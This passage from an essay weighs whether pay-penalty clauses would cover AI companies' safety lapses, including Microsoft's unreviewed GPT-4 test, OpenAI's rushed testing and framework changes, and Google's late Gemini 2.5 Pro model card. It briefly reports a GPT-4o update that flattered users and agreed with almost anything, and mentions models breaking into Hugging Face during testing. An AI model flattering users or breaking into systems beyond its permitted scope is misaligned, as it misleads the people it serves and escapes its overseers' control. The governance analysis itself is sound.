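There is a good argument that a model's low risk does not excuse the lapse. The review was meant to find out what GPT-4 could do, and Microsoft began the test without the result. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's lawyers hired as an expert on non-profit governance, made a similar argument about GPT-4 Turbo. Musk's lawyer asked him to assume that Altman had released it without a safety review and had falsely told others that it needed none. Schizer answered that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. Musk's side was paying him $1,500 an hour, but the argument is sound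 enough without his testimony.

No public account names the person at Microsoft who made the decision. The obvious candidate is the executive who ran Bing, or whoever in that group had authority to start the trial. Microsoft's 2023 paper describes corporate vice-presidents who were accountable for responsible AI and worked with specialists in the product groups. Above them was a Responsible AI Council chaired by the company's president, Brad Smith, and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott. If the same arrangement existed in 2022, the vice-president covering Bing may have been responsible for preventing the lapse. The council's existence doesn't show that Smith and Scott knew of the test, so it would be unfair to cut their pay on that basis alone.

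The people at OpenAI closest to the missed approval were its representatives in the joint review. They did not start the test, but under the draft clause they could still be responsible, though only if it was their job to prevent it, they knew it was coming and they failed to object. If Kokotajlo was right that the Deployment Safety Board later learned of the test and took no action, that was a separate failure, which the missed-approval clause does not cover.

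### What OpenAI's directors were told

Four alleged statements or silences might meet the false-statement trigger, which covers what a person tells the board, a regulator or the public:

| Allegation | Audience | False-statement trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Altman said that the joint safety board had approved three GPT-4 features, when it had approved one | OpenAI's directors | Arguable |
| Altman did not mention the India test | OpenAI's directors | Not met |
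| Altman said that lawyers had cleared a model to skip review | OpenAI's chief technology officer | Not met |
| Microsoft's spokesman said that the India tests had not used GPT-4 | The public | Arguable |

The claim about the three features is the most serious for Altman. As *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarises Hagey's account, Altman told the directors in the winter of 2022, reportedly in December, that the joint safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later learned that it had approved only one. The accuracy of Altman's statement doesn't depend on whether Microsoft had approval for its Indian trial, though both matters involve the same review process and became known to the directors at about the same time.

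If Hagey's account is right, the statement fits the clause closely, because it was about compliance and was made to the board. Altman need not have lied for the clause to apply. A chief executive should check that a safety body has approved something before assuring directors that it has, and the check would have taken one email. He might have relied on a colleague who was wrong, which would reduce the blame but still trigger the clause. Or he might have understood "approved" to include features that the reviewers had provisionally accepted, in which case the clause might not apply.

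Altman's public answers to this kind of accusation have mostly been general. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reports that when he testified on 12 May, he rejected Musk's claim that he had helped to steal a charity and was cross-examined about his credibility. He told the *New Yorker* that he did not remember another disputed conversation, about the terms of a Microsoft investment. Not remembering would be a weak answer to the claim about the three features, because the clause covers what a person should have known at the time.

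Bret Taylor, who became OpenAI's chair after Altman's return, replied for the company to Toner's podcast interview in May 2024. He said that an outside law firm had reviewed Altman's dismissal and concluded that concerns about product safety or security were not the reason for it. Toner's testimony partly supports him. According to Slashdot's summary, she told the court that the directors were not primarily worried about ChatGPT's safety, and that they feared Altman was "inserting words into other people's mouths". But Altman could have misdescribed the approvals even if the directors dismissed him for another reason.

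The law firm's review might have settled the matter, but OpenAI never published a full report of it. Farrow and Marantz found that many current and former employees were shocked at how little the company disclosed. Altman told the reporters he believed that every director who joined after his return had received an oral briefing, and a person with direct knowledge called that a lie. A disputed oral briefing would not be enough for a pay committee, which would want the minutes of the December meeting and the joint safety board's record for each of the three features. If the minutes showed that Altman claimed three approvals and the record showed only one, the verdict would change from arguable to met.

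Altman's silence about India is a weaker case under the draft clause, though many people would find it just as bad. The clause uses the word "tells", and Altman is reported only to have left something out. An omission can make a statement misleading, for instance if he had assured the directors in the same meeting that the joint reviews were working well, but no published account has him saying that. It is also uncertain whether he knew about the test by then, although an employee knew enough to call it a breach, and a chief executive should probably have heard as much. To cover silence, the clause would need to add a duty to speak, for example by penalising anyone who learns of a breach and does not report it to the board within a week.

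Murati's evidence is much stronger, because she gave it under oath and Altman allegedly made the statement to her. The trigger is still not met, because she was a company officer and the draft clause covers only statements to the board, regulators and the public. This looks like a drafting mistake, since someone who wants to avoid a safety review has more reason to mislead a colleague who could insist on it than a regulator. Adding "or anyone responsible for a safety decision" would fix it. If GPT-4 Turbo did launch without a required review, the missed-approval trigger would also apply, but that claim rests on what Musk's lawyer contends and is arguable at best.

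Microsoft's denial to the *New York Times* was a public statement about compliance, because a test without GPT-4 would not have needed the review that Kokotajlo said the company had skipped. Microsoft later contradicted the denial. Shaw may only have repeated what the Bing team told him. If so, the clause should apply to whoever briefed him, provided they knew or should have known which model the test had used, as it did to Larkfield's head of product. Outsiders can't take the question further without knowing who that was.

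### Why one company's pay plan can miss its partner's decision

Even if both companies had adopted all the draft clauses before the test, OpenAI's directors could not have docked the pay of the person who ordered it. That person worked for Microsoft, which awarded their bonus and shares, and OpenAI can't cancel pay that it never promised. It could have penalised only its own staff, none of whom launched anything, and it would have been absurd to dock the pay of a reviewer who had advised against the test.

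Microsoft's plan applies to the person who gave the order, if it covers staff of that rank. But Microsoft's board may never hear of the breach, because the people who called it a breach worked at OpenAI, and some of the evidence, including any advice against the test, would be in OpenAI's files. OpenAI's directors had no evident duty to inform Microsoft's pay committee. They also had a reason to avoid a quarrel with Microsoft, which was about to invest $10 billion in OpenAI in a deal announced in January 2023.

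The wording of Microsoft's clause could also leave a gap. Many misconduct clauses refer to breaches of the law or of "company policy". The joint review came from an arrangement with another company, so a manager could argue that skipping it broke no Microsoft policy. The draft clause therefore refers to "rules or agreements". Even with those words, Microsoft's directors would have to decide that a promise to a partner deserved the same protection as their own rules, while the person who broke it was helping Bing catch up with Google.

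British banking has a partial model for dealing with this, a notice that lets a former employer oblige a new one to cut a replacement bonus. Two AI companies could write something similar into their partnership agreement. If either company's staff found that the other had skipped a joint review, they would have to send the evidence to the other company's pay committee, which would investigate and reply in writing within a set time. The committee could still decide to do nothing. A regulator backs the banks' notice, but a private agreement would depend on each partner's willingness to enforce it against the other.

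## Did OpenAI's shortened testing break a promise?

Microsoft began its India test without the review it had agreed to. OpenAI's staff and outside testers later said that the company did test its models for severe risks, but in days instead of months. This broke a promise only if OpenAI had committed to longer testing, so the answer depends on what its safety framework required at the time.

### From six months to a few days

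The first case to become public was GPT-4o, a successor to GPT-4 that OpenAI launched in May 2024. That July, the *Washington Post* reported that members of OpenAI's safety team had felt pressured to rush a new set of tests for catastrophic risks. OpenAI's leaders had already set the launch date. One of the *Post*'s three anonymous sources said, "We basically failed at the process." The tests took about a week, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni*, and the company had invited staff to a launch party before they began.

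The Washington Examiner's *OpenAI crunched safety testing in one week* reports that a representative of OpenAI's preparedness team, which ran the tests, told the *Post* that the timing had been "squeezed". Windows Central's *OpenAI reportedly sent RSVPs for GPT-4o's launch party even before testing began* reports that OpenAI responded publicly that the launch had been stressful for the safety team but that the company had cut no corners.

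In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that short testing periods had become normal at OpenAI. Its eight sources, all OpenAI staff or outside testers, said they now had days to assess a new model, according to JikGuard's *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months* (2025). They said GPT-4's testers had six months and found some worrying capabilities only after two. OpenAI was about to release o3, a model that reasons at length before answering, and some of its testers reportedly had less than a week. One of them called the haste "reckless". METR, which tested o3 for OpenAI, later wrote under its own name that it had "relatively little time", according to TechTwisted's *AI Safety Concerns Rise as OpenAI's Testing Partner Reveals Limited Evaluation Time*.

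Two narrower complaints in the *Financial Times* report matter more for a pay-penalty trigger because they concern what OpenAI tested as well as how quickly. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* summarises both.

One is about fine-tuning, which means giving a finished model extra training on a narrow subject. Testers do this to bring out knowledge that ordinary questions miss, such as how to make a dangerous germ. OpenAI had reportedly done it only with older, less capable models. Its safety report on o3-mini, a smaller reasoning model, included a result for a fine-tuned GPT-4o but none for fine-tuned versions of newer models.

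The other complaint is that some tests used checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved before it is finished. A former technical employee called this bad practice.

OpenAI answered that automated tests had sped up the work and that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the released models. It also said no agreed standard existed for steps such as fine-tuning, and that it used the best methods available and reported them openly. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company balanced speed and thoroughness well. When Obsolete, a newsletter about AI, asked about the story, a spokesperson pointed to the updated Preparedness Framework. That was a poor answer, because OpenAI published the update days after the *Financial Times* story, and new rules can't show that earlier tests complied with the old ones.

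### What OpenAI had promised

OpenAI published the first version of its framework, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, in December 2023. It replaced that version on 15 April 2025 and released o3 the next day. In May 2026 it added the Frontier Governance Framework.

| | December 2023 | April 2025 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum testing time | None | None | None |
| Required tests | Tests for four kinds of risk, including on fine-tuned versions | An automated set for three kinds of risk; expert studies optional | An automated set, weighed with other evidence |
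| Version to test | With and without safety measures | Enough to estimate what the "deployment candidate" can do | Not stated |
| Who decides on release | Chief executive or a delegate | The same | The same |

The 2023 text came closest to listing tests, but only as illustrations. One would have compared how well biology students planned how to make a dangerous germ using a search engine alone or a search engine and GPT. The pass marks were placeholders ("X%").

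OpenAI made firmer promises about method. It said it would test versions of its models fine-tuned for a particular misuse. It would test before, during and after training, as often as needed to catch any non-trivial change in capability, including whenever there was a "major algorithmic breakthrough". It would then repeat the tests with the safety measures in place, and could release the model only if the remaining risk was "medium" or lower.

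In 2025 OpenAI made the automated tests compulsory for every model the framework covers, but weakened other promises. Fine-tuning became optional for testers, depending on how much access users would have to the model, for example if OpenAI planned to publish its weights. In 2023 OpenAI had promised that independent outsiders would audit its test results, at intervals its Safety Advisory Group would set. Under the 2025 text, outsiders test a model if OpenAI thinks deeper testing is warranted and suitable testers are available. OpenAI also removed persuasion from its tracked risks (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*).

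None of the three texts requires OpenAI to run every test on the exact version it releases. The 2025 wording comes close, but a "candidate" can change between testing and launch, and the tests need only approximate what an attacker could get out of the model.

OpenAI announced another revision in August 2026, after its models broke into the AI company Hugging Face during testing. The changes described in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) concern monitoring, alignment and security, mostly during training, and do not include a minimum testing period before release. Two weeks later, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI was still judging a new model by the existing framework.

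### Haste alone does not meet the trigger

GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, does not meet the missing-safeguard trigger. The trigger depends on the 2023 framework, which required OpenAI to test the model. OpenAI did so, and nobody has publicly named a required test that it left out. OpenAI's later system card rated the model's overall risk as medium, which was low enough for release. "We basically failed at the process" may mean that the team skipped something, or only that the week was very stressful.

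OpenAI's July 2023 pledge to the White House doesn't change that verdict, because the company promised to test before release but not for any particular length of time. The draft clause also covers only the company's own framework.

The same verdict applies to the complaint that o3's testers had only days, because no version of the framework entitled testers to more time. Still, a week may well have been too short to find what GPT-4's testers found in their third month, and METR's comment deserves more weight than an anonymous one.

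The complaint about fine-tuning is much stronger for o1 and o3-mini, which OpenAI released while the 2023 framework was in force. OpenAI had promised to test fine-tuned versions. It might argue that its results for GPT-4o were a fair guide to the newer models, but those were reasoning models, and OpenAI wrote in the 2025 framework that advances in reasoning can unlock new capabilities "without as much training as the previous paradigm". Such an advance sounds like the kind of breakthrough after which it had promised to test again.

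OpenAI's reply about the lack of an agreed standard also misses the point, since it had set a standard for itself. The verdict is only *arguable* because the claim that OpenAI didn't run these tests depends on unnamed sources and on a gap in a published report, and a company can run a test without publishing it. OpenAI could settle the matter by producing the results.

OpenAI tested o3 under its 2023 rules but released it under its 2025 rules, which no longer promised tests on fine-tuned versions of models whose weights stay private. A board that looked only at the release date would find nothing missing, but one that looked at the training period could ask whether OpenAI had skipped tests it still owed. A pay clause should therefore apply the rules in force when testing began, unless the newer rules are stricter. Otherwise, a company could remove a test requirement the day before launch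 and avoid the penalty.

The complaint about checkpoints does not meet the trigger. OpenAI's *o3-mini system card* disclosed the practice, noting some exceptions and stating that "all other evaluations are on the final model". Testing an early version may be unwise if later training adds abilities, but OpenAI had not ruled out doing so.

### The update that flattered users

On 25 April 2025, ten days after the new framework took effect, OpenAI updated the version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT. Users soon complained that it praised bad ideas and agreed with nearly anything they typed. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

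OpenAI explained the decision in a post on 2 May. Its automated tests had looked good, and a trial on a small share of users suggested that people liked the new version. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they hadn't identified flattery as the problem, and OpenAI had no pre-release test for it. The company released the update on the strength of the test and trial results, which it later called the wrong decision.

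This admission is the best grade of evidence, but it doesn't meet the missing-safeguard trigger because no required test was missing. The 2025 framework covers an update only if it might plausibly reach a dangerous capability threshold that existing safeguards don't address. Making a chatbot more agreeable is unlikely to make it better at building weapons or hacking, and flattery was not a tracked risk.

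The testers raised doubts before the launch and the company overruled them, so the problem wasn't a lack of time, as far as OpenAI's account shows. In one respect, this is worse than giving GPT-4o's testers only a week, because a manager who hears a doubt and launches anyway has made a choice that a pay committee can examine.

OpenAI promised in the same post to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the figures look good. Ignoring such a problem in a future release would break that promise, but the draft clause would not cover the breach because OpenAI made the promise in a blog post rather than in its framework. The clause should refer to "a published safety commitment" instead.

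### Would a minimum period work?

The simplest way to penalise rushed testing is to write a minimum testing time into the pay plan. Suppose the clause also applied if "the company releases a new model before the people testing it for severe risks have had 20 working days with it". GPT-4o's testers reportedly had about five, and some of o3's reportedly had a similar time or less. On the public evidence, it would be arguable whether the clause applied in either case, because the figures come from anonymous sources, but access logs would quickly show how long the testers had.

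The main advantage is that a breach would be easy to prove. A pay committee would not have to judge whether a test was good enough, and a chief executive could not claim to have misunderstood.

But a minimum of 20 working days is only four weeks, and GPT-4's testers needed two months to find some of its dangerous abilities. A minimum of 50 working days might have been long enough to catch those, but it would be very hard to meet for a company that releases several models a year. A short minimum gives testers a little more time, but the company can also cite it when testers ask for more.

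It also matters when the testing period starts. If it starts when testers get any version, the company can give them an early checkpoint and replace it on day 19. If every new version restarts the period, the clause would wrongly penalise safety fixes, because a developer who finds a flaw on day 19 would have to delay the launch to fix it.

OpenAI's best objection, and a reasonable one, is that days have become a poor measure of testing. If a model takes five minutes on each of 10,000 automated tasks, one copy needs about 35 days to finish them, while 100 copies working at once need a little over eight hours and test the model just as thoroughly. OpenAI says that it now improves its models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and that its tests have to keep up.

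The objection is weaker for work that people do. A biologist who needs 40 hours to probe a model can't be run in parallel like an automated test, and a laboratory trial can't finish before its experiment does. The 2025 framework lists such trials and expert testing among its "deep dives", which check that the automated tests are measuring the right things. A company that uses automation to shorten the testing period and then drops the deep dives for lack of time loses that check.

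OpenAI also concedes in its 2025 framework that a single round of testing gives "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what a model can do. More time, better prompts or another expert may reveal more. Automation can speed up tests for questions that testers already know to ask, but GPT-4's testers may have needed those two months to work out what to ask.

A minimum number of expert hours would be a better measure than a minimum number of days, but a company could still fill the hours with inexperienced testers. METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a template that developers can copy, has separate headings for qualified test teams and adequate resources, and a pay clause would need to cover both.

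### Would a ban on unfinished tests work?

The alternative is to base the penalty on which tests the company completes rather than how long it spends testing. The clause might apply if "the company releases a model before completing every test on a list fixed before testing began, including a repeat of the automated tests on the version it releases".

This lets a company keep launching quickly. If the whole list takes eight hours, the company can launch the next morning. It also uses OpenAI's argument about automation to answer the complaint about checkpoints, because an automated test that runs overnight is easy to repeat on the finished model.

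| Complaint | Clause as drafted | 20-day minimum | Unfinished-tests rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o tested in about a week | Not met | Arguable | Not met |
| No fine-tuned tests for o1 and o3-mini | Arguable | Not met | Arguable |
| o3 tested in days | Not met | Arguable | Not met |
| Some tests run only on checkpoints | Not met | Not met | Arguable |
| Testers' doubts about the GPT-4o update overruled | Not met | Not met | Not met |

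The verdicts under the unfinished-tests rule assume that each list of planned tests would have included the tests OpenAI's framework promised at the time. The GPT-4o verdict is provisional because OpenAI has never published a list of planned and finished tests for that week. If the preparedness team planned 40 tests and ran 25, for example, OpenAI broke the rule, whatever it has said about cutting corners.

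The weak point is the list of tests. OpenAI doesn't publish one in its framework, and people who want a quick launch could make it short. Setting the list early helps a little, since nobody yet knows which tests will be inconvenient. The company should also give the list to the board's Safety and Security Committee, along with written reasons for any test it later removes. The committee might accept a bad reason, but if the board investigated a disaster two years later, it would at least know who gave that reason.

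The clause should list expert studies separately. Under the 2025 framework, the Safety Advisory Group can ask for such a study, called a deep dive, after seeing the automated results. The clause should add the study to the list as soon as the group requests it, so that leaders who launch before it is finished risk their pay. This would be stricter than the framework, which lets leaders decide without the group. OpenAI already promises "appropriate and proportional corrective action" when it substantiates a breach of its framework, but launching against the group's advice may not be a breach.

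The rule would not have stopped the flattering update, because OpenAI finished the tests it had planned. To cover that case, it would have to require a written answer to any tester who objects before release. A single tester shouldn't be able to block a launch, since testers disagree and some will object to everything, but the written answer would at least identify who overruled the objection.

### Whose pay should be at risk?

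OpenAI's leaders set the May 2024 launch date, according to the *Post*'s sources, but the reports don't name the person who chose it. Under both the 2023 and 2025 versions of the framework, the chief executive or a designee decides whether to release a model. The 2025 version also makes that person responsible for giving the safety work enough resources. Sam Altman would therefore be the first person to ask about GPT-4o, but he may have delegated the decision, so a pay committee would need the approval record before cutting his pay.

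The Safety Advisory Group can advise against a release but cannot block it. OpenAI's leadership appoints its members for one-year terms and decides whether to reappoint them. In April 2025 OpenAI told the newsletter Obsolete that a staff member named Agarwal had led the group for two months. Outsiders had not known this, and some insiders seem to have known little more. A former employee wrote to Obsolete that they "could never really tell what we had promised" or who was working on it.

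The people who run the tests have the least power of all. They don't choose the launch date, the size of their team or, ultimately, whether the model is released. It is even disputed whether their team still exists. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the *Financial Times* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded the preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team remains.

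A carelessly worded clause could still penalize testers first. The draft definition of a responsible person includes anyone who "had the job of preventing" the lapse, and a tester's job is to prevent unsafe releases. The bank rules similarly cover senior control staff, but those staff may have the authority to stop a trade, while the equivalent person at OpenAI can only write a report.

Suppose a tester has finished 25 of her 40 tests by Friday, and the launch is on Monday. If signing off incomplete tests puts her bonus at risk, she can protect it by cutting the other 15 from the plan or by marking hurried tests as complete. The chief executive then receives a clean report and can truthfully say later that nobody warned him. If the penalty instead falls on whoever approves the release, she loses nothing by reporting that she finished only 25, and he has a good reason to read her report.

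The definition therefore needs an exception for anyone who recorded, before the release, which tests were unfinished or what worried them. The record should have to be specific, because otherwise testers would paste the same general warning into every report and the people deciding on a launch would stop reading it. The exception also shouldn't protect a tester who invents a result or hides a bad one, since that misleads whoever decides on the launch.

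## Was the late Gemini 2.5 Pro model card a breach?

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable AI model, on 25 March 2025 and published the first model card for it 22 days later. A model card is a developer's report on a model's abilities, tests and risks. Google had promised governments that it would publish such reports but had not promised a date, just as OpenAI had never promised a minimum testing time. Whether the card was late depends on when a report is due and what counts as a release.

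### From launch to a full account

| Date in 2025 | Days after launch | What Google did |
|---|---|---|
| 25 March | 0 | Released an "experimental" version |
| 2 April | 8 | Told Fortune that a model card was "forthcoming" |
| 16 April | 22 | Published the first card |
| 28 April | 34 | Added test results for dangerous abilities and a mention of outside testers |
| 17 June | 84 | Declared the model generally available and linked to a technical report |
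| By 29 August | 157 | Told TIME that the UK AI Security Institute had received the model only after release |

Google first released Gemini 2.5 Pro to developers on AI Studio, its site for trying out its models, and to paying users of the Gemini chatbot. In *Gemini 2.5*, Kavukcuoglu (2025), chief technology officer of Google's AI division, Google DeepMind, announced that the model led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". Google opened it to all Gemini users before the end of March, according to *The latest AI news we announced in March* (2025). TIME puts the number of free users in the hundreds of millions.

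Gemini 2.5 Pro had no published safety report when Nolan and Kahn (2025) wrote *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*. Google told them it had tested the model before release, but did not answer when they asked whether the British or American government institutes had also tested it.

Google's first card, the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), has a cover and seven numbered pages, though Fortune counted six pages and TIME eight. Most of it covers training, hardware and benchmark scores. The safety results come from five automated tests, which measured things like how often the model broke Google's content rules and how preachy its refusals sounded. Google gave no results for weapons or hacking and did not mention outside testers.

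The update of 28 April brought the document to 17 pages and added useful results. Google sets "alert thresholds" well below the level of ability it considers dangerous, so that it has time to prepare. In a revision dated 9 May, Google reported that the March model had crossed the alert threshold for helping people carry out serious cyberattacks. The model had not reached the dangerous level, but Google thought a version released in the next few months might, and it was speeding up its protections. The public had been using the model for about five weeks before it could read about the risk that most worried Google's testers.

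Google's technical report, *Gemini 2.5*, was out by 17 June, when Doshi (2025) linked to it in *We're expanding our Gemini 2.5 family of models*. Google declared the model generally available the same day. Fortune later dated the report to late June, months after the full release, which is unfair to Google.

In that report Google described its outside testers, without naming them, as paid groups with expertise in areas such as biology, hacking and AI systems that act on their own. They had several weeks with the model, but they concentrated on a version released on 6 May, six weeks after the launch, and did not test the final one. Google later told TIME that the outside experts Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis had received the model. Neither the cards nor the technical report contains evidence that any outsider tested the model before 25 March.

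### What Google had promised

In the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), Google and six other companies committed to "publish reports for all new significant model public releases within scope". The reports were to include the safety tests conducted and the results of adversarial testing. The companies also promised "internal and external red-teaming", or adversarial testing by their own staff and by outsiders. Both promises applied only to models more powerful overall than the current industry frontier.

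Google doesn't seem to have argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro fell outside that scope. It could have pointed to the model's first card, where it reported a score of 63.8% on a test of fixing real software faults, against 70.3% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But that argument would have been hard to make, because Google had announced the model a month earlier as the leader on common benchmarks.

Google repeated the reporting promise in Seoul. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archive copy of the text, has the signatories agreeing "to publicly report model or system capabilities, limitations" and suitable uses. In paragraph I they promised to assess risks before deploying a model, considering outside evaluations "as appropriate". In paragraph VIII they promised to "explain how, if at all, external actors, such as governments" take part in assessing risk.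 (TIME and Fortune both date the summit to February 2024. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) first appeared on 21 May.)

### The lawmakers' letter and two answers to it

On 29 August 2025 the campaign group PauseAI UK published an open letter to Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, signed by 60 British parliamentarians from several parties. The web page now lists 63 signatories, including Des Browne, a former defence secretary. PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) calls the release "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public", relying on paragraph VIII. It asks Google to define deployment as the moment the public can use a model, to publish a timetable for future safety reports, and to name each model's outside testers and the dates of their work.

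The lawmakers were a little harsh on Google about the timing. They wrote that only a minimal card had appeared after a month, but by about then Google had already replaced it with the longer version. They were right that even the longer version had almost nothing on who the outside testers were.

PauseAI's *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, a background paper for the letter, argues that Google broke the "spirit" of paragraph I by reporting late and not mentioning outside tests. It says Google "explicitly" broke paragraph VIII by not disclosing whether governments were involved, even when reporters asked.

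In April, a Google spokesperson called any suggestion that the company had gone back on its commitments "inaccurate" (Kahn and Nolan, 2025, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*). In August, Google said that it was keeping its public commitments and that its models underwent checks by the UK institute and others, with Gemini 2.5 "no exception" (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). Readers could easily take this to mean that the institute checked the model before release. The August statement was badly worded, but it does not meet the false-statement trigger because Google gave TIME the real order of events.

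Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety practices, raised a better objection than Google did. He pointed out that Google had promised to report, and that neither text required the report to come out on the day of release. After someone replied and directed him to PauseAI's paper, he agreed that on balance Google had not fully complied with the Seoul commitments. He still thought xAI and Meta did far worse.

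The wording supports him on the date. The Seoul signatories set a deadline for one document, their safety frameworks, which were due by the next summit in France. They set no deadline here.

Still, a company that promises a report without setting a date can't wait forever. When a contract sets no time for delivery, courts usually require it within a reasonable time, and the document's purpose helps determine what is reasonable. The White House's introduction to the 2023 commitments described a duty to make products safe "before introducing them to the public", and listed outside testing and publication of the results as part of that duty. The introduction isn't one of the numbered commitments, but it's a good guide to what everyone thought the reports were for.

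Google's own defence also makes 22 days hard to justify. If it had finished its tests before 25 March, it only needed to write up the results, and if it hadn't, it had released the model before finishing them, which is worse than publishing a card late. Kevin Bankston, who advises the Center for Democracy and Technology on AI policy, suspected that the tests weren't finished. A change between the two versions of the card is weak evidence for this. In April Google listed its tests for dangerous abilities among those "held prior to release". By 9 May it had dropped that phrase and moved the tests to their own section, where it wrote that tests of the older Gemini 2.0 had given it confidence about 2.5. The change may only be editorial, so a pay committee should ask for the dates of the tests.

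The outside-testing complaint is weaker than it looks under paragraph I, because "as appropriate" leaves the choice to Google. The Seoul text also did not oblige Google to give the model to the UK institute before release. It refers to signatories' "home governments", meaning those of the countries where they are headquartered, which for Google is the United States. The complaint might fit an earlier promise better. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* reports that four leading developers agreed at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit to let governments test their systems before release. By April 2024 three of them reportedly had not done so. If Google was one of the four, giving the institute Gemini 2.5 Pro after release would be a much clearer breach.

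Google seems not to have used one possible defence on paragraph VIII. It had already described its outside testing programme in the technical report for Gemini 1.5, and the Seoul signatories promised to explain how outsiders take part in "the process", not to list them for each model. That is a fair reading of the commitment, but a general description from the previous year would not have told anyone whether a government had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is what reporters were asking.

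The late-disclosure trigger is *arguable*, because Google's promise could reasonably mean either that a report is due with the release or that it is due at some point afterwards. The dates are not in doubt, because they come from Google's own documents rather than anonymous sources.

### "Experimental", "preview" and "generally available"

On 3 April Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that the model had no card because it was an "experimental" release. According to TIME's summary of her explanation, Google releases such models in a limited way, collects feedback, improves them, and publishes a card at full launch. Google had already offered the model to every Gemini user when she gave this explanation, whereas the policy she described would make sense for a trial with a few thousand volunteers.

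When the first card appeared, Google had changed the model's label from "experimental" to "preview" without changing the model. The scores on the card came from a version whose identifier included "exp-03-25", and Google confirmed in a footnote to the May revision that the card's "Preview" was the experimental model of 25 March.

The lawmakers argued that a model which anyone on the internet can use has been "deployed in every meaningful sense", and they were surely right about the ordinary meaning of "deployed". The "experimental" label makes no difference to someone asking the model for help with a cyberattack, though it can matter to cautious businesses, which won't build on a model that the company may change or withdraw without notice.

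Google did keep the promise it made in the first card to publish a detailed technical report once the 2.5 series became generally available. It also published the card 62 days before that point, sooner than Doshi's explanation implied. But Google decides when a product's label changes, and it kept Gmail in "beta" for five years. According to *Gemini 2.5* (Basu Mallick and Kilpatrick, 2025), the version that became generally available on 17 June was identical to a preview released on 5 June, so only the label had changed.

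### Other late and missing cards

OpenAI had done much the same a few weeks earlier. In February 2025 it launched Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes long reports, and published the safety report 22 days later, by TIME's count. OpenAI responded that it had tested the product rigorously before launch. Like Google's response, this suggests the product might have been safe to launch but doesn't explain the three-week delay in publishing the report.

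OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 and published no safety report for it. Its reason was that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model", because OpenAI's reasoning models, such as o3 and o4-mini, did better on many benchmarks. Kahn and Nolan pointed out that OpenAI was also advertising GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, which had undergone a safety evaluation, so nobody outside the company could know whether the newer model had crossed a safety threshold that the older one had not.

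OpenAI's explanation is a fair reading of its promises. The May revision of Google's model card lists GPT-4.1 at 66.3% on a test of graduate-level science questions and the March version of Gemini 2.5 Pro at 84.0%. GPT-4.1 was that far behind a rival already on the market, so it was not beyond the frontier. But it was still a new model that many programmers would use, and a promise limited to the frontier does not cover such models.

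Grok 4 is the worst of these cases. xAI released it in July 2025, and TIME reported on 29 August that xAI had yet to publish any safety report. xAI's model card is dated 20 August, so either TIME missed it or xAI posted it later. Even if the date is right, the card came about six weeks after launch. xAI had not joined the 2023 White House commitments, but it had signed the Seoul ones. Press coverage of the Gemini letter includes no explanation from xAI for the delay.

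### Has disclosure at launch improved?

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, improves on the White House and Seoul texts, which set no date, by tying the publication of risk summaries to deployment. A company might still argue, along the lines of Google's explanation in April 2025, that an experimental release isn't a deployment.

It is harder to tell whether practice has improved. OpenAI published reports with o3 in April 2025 and GPT-5 that August, so a company can publish a report on release day even when it is in a hurry. In the most thorough recent comparison of companies, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026. For sharing information, Anthropic got a B+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a B-, and xAI a D. Those grades cover ten indicators, including whether companies publish the standing instructions they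 give their models and how they lobby on regulation, but none measures whether a model card arrives on time.

The overall grades give little reason for optimism. Between the winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions, Google DeepMind stayed at C, OpenAI slipped from C+ to C, and xAI fell from D to F. Nobody seems to have published a count of how many frontier models in 2026 came with a safety report on the day of release, though compiling one would take an afternoon and answer the question directly.

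### Three deadlines for a pay clause

The board could write a specific deadline into the pay plan, even though the company's promises are vague. The trigger would be met if the company failed to publish a safety report on a new frontier model by the day the public can first use the model, the day the company declares it generally available, or a set time after first public use, such as 30 days.

| Release | Due at first public use | Due at general availability | Due within 30 days |
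|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, first card (day 22) | Met | Not met | Not met |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, dangerous-ability results (day 34) | Met | Not met | Met |
| Deep Research (day 22) | Met | Arguable | Not met |
| GPT-4.1 (no report) | Not met | Not met | Not met |
| Grok 4 (about six weeks or later) | Met | Arguable | Met |

GPT-4.1 triggers none of the three versions because the clause covers only frontier models. It would trigger all three if the clause covered every new model. The other two verdicts are "arguable" because neither OpenAI nor xAI labelled its launch a trial, so a pay committee would have to decide when the product became generally available.

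General availability is the worst of the three deadlines. It would have allowed Google to go 84 days without publishing a model card, and an executive whose bonus depended on the clause could avoid the penalty by keeping the "preview" label on the product.

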